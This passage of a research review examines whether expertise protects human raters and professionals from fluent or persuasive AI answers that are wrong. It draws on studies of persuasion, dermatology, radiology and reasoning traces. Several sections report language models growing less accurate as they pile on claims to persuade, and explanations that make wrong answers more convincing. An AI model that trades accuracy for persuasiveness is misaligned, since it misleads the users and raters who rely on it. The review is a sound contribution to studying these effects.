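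In 2015, Fazio and colleagues reported evidence that repetition often makes statements seem truer even to people who know the answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* re-analyses one of their experiments, in which 39 people judged 176 statements true or false. Half the statements concerned things most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half were obscure, such as one about Billy the Kid's surname. Participants had already seen half of each kind. They tended to rely on how easy a statement was to process, even when they had the knowledge to judge it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that people who accept climate science also believed sceptical claims more after seeing them repeated.

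Knowledge may still offer some protection, since a small shift towards "true" counts as an illusory truth effect even if most people still reject the falsehood. Fazio and colleagues also sorted their statements by what people in general know, so some participants will have lacked the knowledge they were assumed to have. The results for repetition may not apply to polished writing, because other ways of making statements easier to process, such as printing them in higher contrast, have given mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. The effect can also disappear when people concentrate on accuracy, according to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. Raters told to check facts may therefore be less vulnerable than people casually reading trivia.

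Knowledge can also make people overconfident about what they know. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* defines overclaiming as claiming knowledge or abilities that one does not or cannot have, for example because the subject does not exist. Atir and colleagues found in 2015 that people who felt expert in a subject were more likely to claim knowledge of terms that the researchers had made up. Väth and colleagues cite research on a "curse of expertise", in which specialists overestimate how well they understand their own field. Language models sometimes invent plausible terms and references, and the overclaiming result suggests that a rater who feels expert in the subject might accept them as familiar.

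### Persuasion by language models

Recent experiments test how well language models persuade people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, but results varied with the model, the topic and the form of the conversation. In two large comparisons from 2025 and 2026, models were mostly more persuasive than people. These experiments provide more evidence about accuracy than about knowledge.

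*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a test of false acceptance because it used quiz questions with two possible answers. The researchers paid 888 people for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person offered a bonus or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question, and the quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the average results, and the first row gives the shares who chose each answer without persuasion.

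| Persuader | Chose the right answer when urged to | Chose the wrong answer when urged to | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 1.1 | 0 |
| Person | 78% | 38% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Claude | 82% | 45% | 1.1 | −0.4 |

Persuasion made people more willing to accept whatever answer the persuader argued for, but did not change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People did learn from experience, as Claude's influence fell by about one percentage point per question and fell sharply after someone had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers. Liu and colleagues did not test whether prior knowledge changed the effect of persuasion.

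Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers check the persuader's claims instead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale for each extra claim, but they also tended to become less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to fill its answers with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, because telling another model to make information up did not make it more persuasive. The researchers collected data on participants' political knowledge, but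 their main results do not compare more knowledgeable participants with less knowledgeable ones.

The same study included a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. When the researchers used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies from two open models, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. They trained the reward model on changes of opinion, though, rather than ratings of quality.

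Knowledge made a difference in the most recent experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, whom the models beat by 4.6 points. Across the studies with laypeople and debaters, the models' lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among people who knew more. The difference was statistically reliable, but most of the lead remained. These figures only compare the models with human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge reduced the models' total effect.

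In the 2026 results, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot. When the researchers limited a model's messages to the length and speed of a debater's, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its lead over the debaters disappeared.

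That fits the peripheral route, since people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that each claim may instead persuade a little on its own, or that more claims may make it likelier that one of them suits the listener. They also found evidence that doesn't fit the peripheral account well. Opinions formed without much thought should fade sooner. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but they had kept at least as large a share of it as the human persuaders had kept of theirs. The role of confident wording is also unsettled. Liu and colleagues found that words like "completely" and "absolutely" partly explained Claude's advantage, but in the 2026 experiments the models used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive.

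### Predictions for raters

Unlike the people in these experiments, raters usually read a finished answer from a model that nobody has told to persuade them. In the 2025 political study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the effect sizes should not carry over directly to raters. The direction of the effects might, in which case non-experts would favour longer answers with more factual claims, whether or not the claims are true.

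The elaboration likelihood model predicts that experts will be less responsive to such cues, but only if they also have a reason to think carefully and enough time to do so. A pharmacist with three minutes per answer and no interest in the result may judge much as a layperson does. By the same logic, telling raters to concentrate on accuracy should help the pharmacist more than the layperson, who has little knowledge to check the answer against. The online neuroscience experiment suggests that experts may also be better at ignoring irrelevant additions than at spotting a bad explanation. Experiments that give experts and novices the same AI advice can test these two abilities separately.

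The results on overclaiming suggest caution about letting raters decide which answers they are qualified to judge. Google reportedly told raters to rate the parts of a prompt "you understand", which relies on raters knowing where their understanding ends. People who wrongly believe they are experts will not skip the question, so a short test on the subject should predict correct ratings better than raters' own estimates of their expertise.

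## Experiments giving experts and novices the same AI advice

To compare experts with novices, researchers can give both groups advice from the same AI, make some of it wrong, and count how often each group follows it. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where a case usually has an accepted correct answer and people's training is easy to compare.

### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

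*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

After a short lesson on warning signs, each lay person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI trained on skin images also gave a diagnosis, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of its advice:

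- the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it, with no explanation
- the same with a heat map of the parts of the photograph that influenced the AI
- the same with three similar photographs
- the same with a few written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the other AI's diagnosis and asked it to explain this to a lay person, listing only criteria it was certain of. Wrong diagnoses therefore came with a confident justification, just as right ones did.

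About half the participants judged each photograph on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The rest saw the advice from the start and reconsidered later with the advice hidden. The table shows, in percentage points, how the advice changed the accuracy of lay people who judged before seeing it.

| Version of the advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
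|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the bare diagnosis, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations (p = 0.03). This pattern would be expected if the explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer without helping them judge it. Persuasion affected Liu and colleagues' quiz takers in the same way, shifting their criterion but not their discrimination.

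In one of the misleading cases, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign and was visible in the photograph, but harmless moles of this kind can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely invented features but often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. A lay person who checked such an explanation against the photograph would have found it confirmed, since spotting the error required knowing how strongly asymmetry indicates melanoma.

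Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people who read a written explanation gained about 9 points more than those who saw similar photographs, and about 11 more than those who saw a heat map. Written explanations apparently persuaded lay people even when the reasons given were bad.

### When following the AI pays off

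Lay people's overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% because the AI was right five times out of six. In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, study co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that wrong advice hurt more than right advice helped, and that people gained only because the AI was very good.

A short calculation shows how good it had to be. If the AI is right a share p of the time, people who read written explanations change in accuracy by this many points on average:

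13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. At the study's accuracy of 83%, people gain nearly 8 points, and at 50% they lose about 4. With the bare diagnosis, the break-even point is almost the same, at 63%, so written explanations mainly made the gains and losses from following the AI larger. The calculation assumes that people would trust a less accurate AI just as much, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

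Deference helped these lay people only because most of the advice was right. A rater who compares two answers to a contested question may lack that advantage. If the answers contradict each other, at most one is right, so answers in such pairs are right at most half the time, however accurate the model is in general. Trusting the AI because it is usually right makes sense for a patient with a single diagnosis, but it gives a rater no reason to prefer either of two answers from the same AI, so the rater has to choose by knowledge or by presentation. The 61% threshold doesn't carry over exactly, because a rater picks between answers instead of revising their own judgement.

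### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. Most photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the rest showed other common conditions. On average, the AI correctly diagnosed about 9.5 of the 12 photographs.

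Before they saw the advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, accuracy changed by at most about 2 points among physicians who had judged first, with any version of the advice, and none of these changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and Zewe writes that clinicians caught them.

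The results don't establish this, because the physicians had few right answers before they saw the advice. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, and wrong advice with written explanations lowered it by 21 points. If they were about as accurate as usual on the photographs shown with wrong advice, they abandoned roughly 30% of their right answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered physicians' accuracy by only 3.5 points, from 11.5% to 8%. The experiment could easily have missed such a drop, since only about 75 physicians judged before seeing the advice and each was shown two or three wrong diagnoses.

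Accuracy also misses some cases in which physicians followed bad advice. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another that the AI suggested was swayed, but scored zero both times. This could have happened often, because nearly nine in ten initial diagnoses were wrong. It could not happen to lay people, who had only two options.

The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if their final answers were right only on photographs where the AI was also right. After adjustment for age, reasoning skill and other differences, physicians were deferential 6.7 percentage points less often than students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Across both groups, people who knew more about skin disease were deferential 7.3 points less often than those who knew less. Each extra right answer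 on a three-question reasoning test was associated with a further drop of 4.4 points, so skill at catching trick questions may matter about as much as being a physician rather than a student.

Even this comparison mixes deference with ignorance. The task is so hard that a physician of average skill who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 74% chance of getting every photograph on which the AI erred wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. Physicians may therefore look less deferential than students partly because they recognise more diseases. Zewe's article highlights that deferential participants did worse without the AI, but this is partly because the measure is more likely to count less skilled participants as deferential.

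The study's own analysis does not show that resilience rose steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI says it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were deferential 16 points less often, but those with more than 20 years were deferential only 3 points less often, with a very wide margin of error. At least one physician is recorded as under 18, which suggests some mistakes in the data on participants.

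Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians, however, gained about 10 points less from right advice with a written explanation than without one, and explanations did not make wrong advice more harmful. Neither the smaller gain nor the difference from the effect on lay people was statistically significant. But the explanations did seem to help physicians tell when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any AI advice. When the AI misled lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

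Explanations may be more useful to people who specialise in the exact task. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. But while 34 of them improved with the explanation, 20 got worse.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also report that people deferred more when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own view. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was about 8 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first. It was higher for all four versions of the advice, though the difference was not significant for any of them. Because each version went to different people, the four similar results are more convincing together than any one alone.

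The evidence is weaker for physicians. The largest difference was with written explanations, where the deferential share was 19 points higher when the advice came first. Adjusting for other differences between participants reduced this to 12 points (p = 0.15). When the advice was only a diagnosis, the order made almost no difference. Columbia DBMI's statement that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" is therefore too strong. Still, a real effect of that size would matter, and the experiment had too few physicians to rule it out.

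The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. When a system is right about 80% of the time, deferring to it more can correct some answers and spoil others, so the effects can cancel out. This result doesn't settle whether raters should commit to an answer before reading the AI's, because the answers they read may be wrong far more often.

### Birdwatchers, radiologists and other doctors

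Three other experiments gave people with different levels of knowledge the same task. The gap in knowledge was widest in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024), which asked 136 people to identify birds from photographs. The researchers used a short test, rather than job title or self-description, to sort them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Participants identified each of 12 birds first alone and then with advice from an AI that got about half of them right. The advice came with either a one-sentence description of the bird's features or three photographs of similar birds. Some of these explanations did not fit the species the AI had named.

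| Group and type of explanation | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |

A person who copied the AI every time would have scored 50%. Experts scored higher, so they were combining the AI's knowledge with their own. Non-experts scored just under 50%, as expected if they mostly followed the AI.

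When the AI was wrong and a participant had started with the right answer, experts kept that answer significantly more often than non-experts did. This is the most direct evidence of the protective effect, but the non-experts' result rests on very little data. Together, the 53 non-experts gave only 46 right answers unaided, and the AI contradicted only some of these. Several were probably lucky guesses, which participants could reasonably give up.

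Even bird experts often gave up correct answers after seeing wrong AI advice. They kept their correct answers 57% of the time when the photographs did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when all three photographs showed the species the AI had wrongly named. One likely reason for the difference is that experts took any mismatch as a warning that the AI was wrong, and they had no such warning when the photographs all matched its answer.

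Morrison and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded, using words such as "definitely" in some and "might be" in others. This had no detectable effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Confident wording alone may have less influence than apparent evidence, at least when the explanation is a single sentence.

Raters are often qualified people working outside their own subject. *Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021) tested a similar situation by comparing 138 radiologists with 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, who read chest X-rays at work but don't specialize in it. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two. About 42% of the non-radiologists made a wrong diagnosis in both of those cases, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Some would have erred without any advice, so these figures overstate how often the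 advice caused the errors.

Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, while the other physicians did not. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever its supposed source, so the radiologists' distrust of AI evidently did not help them notice when a particular answer was wrong.

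*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) compared 27 radiologists who differed mainly in experience. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. The radiologists rated breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

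| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience made a noticeable difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Similarly, the expert and non-expert in the two-weight example were hard to tell apart whenever the fluent answer was correct. Most of the benefit went to the very experienced, and moderate experience added only 5 points. When the supposed AI gave a wrong rating, even the most experienced radiologists were also wrong more than half the time. The suggestions were simple category labels, with no prose to make them persuasive.

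### Right advice that experts reject

People with knowledge of their own can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Among participants in the bird experiment who started with a wrong answer, non-experts were more likely than experts to switch when the AI was right. The physicians who gained less from written explanations in the dermatology study may have been similarly cautious.

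*Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists in the assessment of Barrett's esophagus* (Meinikheim et al., 2024) covers a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists, some of them experts in the condition, watched 96 videos and decided whether each showed early cancer or its precursors. The AI alone was right 81% of the time and the experts alone 72%. Non-experts improved with the AI's help, but both groups remained significantly less accurate than the AI, so even the experts would have done better by copying its answers. Because each question had only two possible answers, this means that both groups overruled correct AI answers more often than incorrect ones.

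The same thing can happen outside experiments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital systems that did not change patients' outcomes because clinicians rejected any recommendation that conflicted with their first judgement. It also cites an experiment in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians.

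How much this resistance harms preference data depends on its source. General distrust of AI should do little harm when a rater compares two AI answers, because it counts equally against both. Overconfidence in one's own opinion is more damaging. An expert with an outdated belief about drug interactions will prefer the answer that agrees with it over the correct one. This error is likely to become more common as models overtake the experts who rate them, and it is hard to detect if those experts also supply the gold labels.

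### What 45 medical studies add up to

Jackson and colleagues reviewed experiments and hospital trials published between June 2013 and May 2025 in which health professionals used AI advice. Of the 45 studies they included, 34 examined expertise. The results were mixed on most outcomes, as the table shows.

| Outcome | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Following the AI's advice | Experts followed it less in 5 studies; no clear relationship in 5 |
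| Attitude to the AI | Experts trusted it less or found it less helpful in 4 studies; no relationship in 1 |
| Improvement with the AI's help | Similar for both groups in 9 studies; larger for non-experts in 6; larger for experts in 2 |

Of the ten studies, half found that experts followed the AI's advice less often than novices, and none found that they followed it more often. The other half found no clear relationship, but this doesn't disprove a protective effect of expertise, since a study with few participants can miss a relationship that exists. Following the AI less often also doesn't show that experts can tell right advice from wrong. Only two studies in more than a decade of research found the more relevant result, that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in particular.

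Several features of the review limit how far it applies to AI raters. All the participants were health professionals, so the "non-experts" were often junior doctors or doctors from another specialty. The gap in expertise between a crowdworker and a pharmacist is much wider, so the protective effect could be larger. The review also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would exclude both the mammography and the endoscopy experiments. Most importantly, 29 of the 45 studies used images or video, and only three used large language models. The studies mostly tested whether doctors accept a label or a number, while an AI rater usually has to judge several paragraphs of prose.

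Studies that added explanations had mixed results. In three of them, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's wrong recommendations. One study found that experts who considered the explanations useful performed worse. Another found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts, as one would expect if only the experts could check them. A single study found that clinicians and AI did better together when the AI's recommendation came first, so it isn't settled in medicine either that people should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

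### How much protection to expect from an expert rater

The X-ray and mammography experiments give a rough idea of how much expertise protects against wrong advice. Radiologists were about a third less likely than other physicians to get both misleading X-ray cases wrong (28% against 42%). Very experienced mammogram readers were also about a third less likely than inexperienced ones to give a wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong (54% against 80%). The similarity between these results is partly luck, because the measures differ and neither experiment perfectly isolates the effect of the advice. The gap between physicians and medical students in the dermatology study was smaller, and half the relevant studies in the medical review found no clear gap. A moderate protective effect that varies a lot by task fits these results better than the "firewall" that Columbia DBMI describes.

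The effect of expertise also seems to be narrow. The doctors in internal and emergency medicine had years of training and still did worse than radiologists on X-rays. A medical degree is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can rate an answer about a particular scan, and a short test like the one for birdwatchers would probably be better. Expertise also doesn't help much when someone cannot reach an answer independently. The physicians in the dermatology study were experts by any ordinary standard, but they had no correct diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's on nearly nine in ten photographs.

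None of these experiments cleanly compares how experts and lay people respond to the same wrong answers in long, fluent prose. The dermatology study included lay people and written explanations but gave physicians a different task. The bird experiment gave everyone the same task, but its explanations were only a sentence or a few pictures. The evidence that written explanations sway lay people is stronger than the evidence that they fail to sway experts. A developer who hires specialists can expect them to accept fewer wrong answers than crowdworkers do, but still to miss many errors that come with plausible support.

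## Experiments on explanations with people who cannot check the answer

In the dermatology study, correct advice helped lay people most and wrong advice hurt them most when it came with written reasons. To study such reasons more closely, researchers in other experiments recruit people who are unlikely to know the answer, show them right and wrong AI answers, and vary the material that comes with each. An explanation here means the supporting text a chatbot adds to an answer, which may have little to do with how the model reached that answer.

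### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. An invented AI called Theta answered four of each person's questions correctly and four wrongly. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation written by ChatGPT, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web.

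| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The last column is the simple measure of discrimination. It starts below zero because the researchers picked questions whose wrong answers sound more plausible than the right ones, so the level is not typical of questions in general.

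Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost 5. People did not get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and may have improved slightly. The harm came from people being more willing to accept whatever Theta answered. Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. When an explanation accompanied the sources, most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared, and people again accepted 77% of them.

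Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. Bare answers averaged 2.58 when right and 2.81 when wrong. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to prefer answers with explanations, but it could learn almost nothing about which answers were correct. Right answers scored noticeably higher than wrong ones only when the response included both an explanation and sources (5.99 against 5.44).

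Some of the benefit of sources probably came from people who read them. Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they didn't, and 20% if there were no links. Because participants chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about two minutes on the question instead of one, and still accepted the wrong answer more than half the time. Kim and colleagues had found the links to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made Theta more credible, so worse sources might make an answer seem just as credible without giving readers the means to refute it.

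Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the gap. Spotting these contradictions took no specialist knowledge, and the researchers expect contradictions to reduce agreement less when it does.

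Whether people see an explanation seems to matter more than how forcefully it is worded. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, either alone or with an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but their accuracy did not change detectably. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had a weaker effect on how often people followed the AI. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was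 on wrong predictions. Confident wording also made no detectable difference in the bird experiment.

### Hard science problems with five kinds of explanation

People can sometimes use hunches and general knowledge to judge answers to trivia questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tried to prevent this by using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online, who had met the basic concepts but were unlikely to solve the problems. Each person judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of their basic pay, which gave them some incentive to judge carefully.

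The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer
- the answer with a summary of that trace, similar to what several AI companies show their users
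- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against it.

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers, with discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c) calculated from those rates. A more negative criterion means people were more willing to accept answers.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
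| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' results, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with none, and by d′ they did about as well with the reasoning trace as with the two-sided explanation. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved this ability. The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one with which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. They also did both with the summary and, by a fifth of a point, with the trace.

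The two-sided explanation differs from the trace in its effect on the criterion, or how readily people accept an answer. People who read either explanation became better at judging answers, but only those who read the trace also became readier to accept them. The two-sided explanation therefore looks safer for someone who asks a chatbot a single question and acts on the reply, because they would accept fewer wrong answers. For a rater who compares two answers that both come with a trace, the trace should serve about as well, because the extra readiness to accept favours neither answer.

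These results rest on very little data. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point gap between the two-sided explanation and the bare answer is about seven judgements, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Each d′ in the table could easily be off by 0.35, and chance could explain even the largest difference between them. The true margins are probably wider, because these calculations treat each person's eight judgements as independent. One-sided explanations raised the false acceptance rate by only 4 points here, so the claim that they mislead depends more on the larger experiments.

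### Familiarity with the question

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. This gives a rough measure of their expertise on each question. The table shows the share of answers that each group judged correctly.

| Condition | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
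| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Two-sided explanation | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation, as one would expect if they just compared the AI's answer with their own. This group made few judgements, because the researchers had picked participants who would rarely know the solution. In the middle group, three kinds of explanation helped by similar amounts, but the summary helped much less.

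The people in the right-hand column are most like a crowdworker rating an answer on an unfamiliar subject. With the one-sided explanation, they did barely better than chance, and 54% of the answers they accepted were wrong, the same share as with no explanation. The share was 44% with the trace and 46% with the two-sided explanation. The ordinary chatbot format, an answer followed by reasons to believe it, therefore seems to have given almost no usable information to people who could not solve the problem. Because the samples are so small, this result is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a finding.

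Participants nevertheless rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided explanation, 64% for the summary and 57% for the trace. Helpfulness ratings would therefore have favoured the explanation with the highest false acceptance rate and ranked the trace, which had the best discrimination, last.

People judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful. In those cases they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. Perhaps R1's reasoning was more muddled when it was making mistakes, and readers could notice this without following the chemistry. If so, training a model to produce tidier reasoning would remove one of the few clues that non-experts can use.

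### Explanations for the wrong verdict

The explanations in these experiments supported whatever answer the AI had given. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a wrong verdict separately from the added effect of an explanation. The 589 participants rated 20 true and false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had prompted to complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports the wrong verdict, whatever the cause.

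A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.3. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief and the explanation lowered it further. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the explanation reliably increased it.

The paper's title refers to a different result, that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. This doesn't necessarily mean falsehoods are easier to argue for, because someone who already leans towards the truth has little room to move when an honest explanation agrees with them and a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may explain the difference.

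Logical validity made a difference to some of these explanations. In the study, an explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. Lay readers can sometimes check this. In the ibuprofen example, suppose an answer claims that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril because millions of people take ibuprofen for back pain. The reason is true, but a reader needs no pharmacology to notice that it has no bearing on the combination. If the reason were instead that drugs acting on different parts of the body never interact, the conclusion would follow, but the premise is false, and only someone with medical knowledge would know that.

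Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they were logically invalid (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the experiment detected no difference in how much valid and invalid deceptive explanations lowered belief. They recommend teaching people to spot bad arguments. This should help with the first kind of error about ibuprofen but not the second, and as models improve, their mistakes are more likely to be of the second kind.

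People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more than others did when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation. Overconfidence could be the reason, which would fit the experiments on overclaiming. But participants rated their knowledge only after rating their belief, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. Nobody tested what they actually knew. High scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers didn't detectably protect people either, although scores on a similar test did predict less deference in the dermatology study.

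### Reasons to reject a proposal

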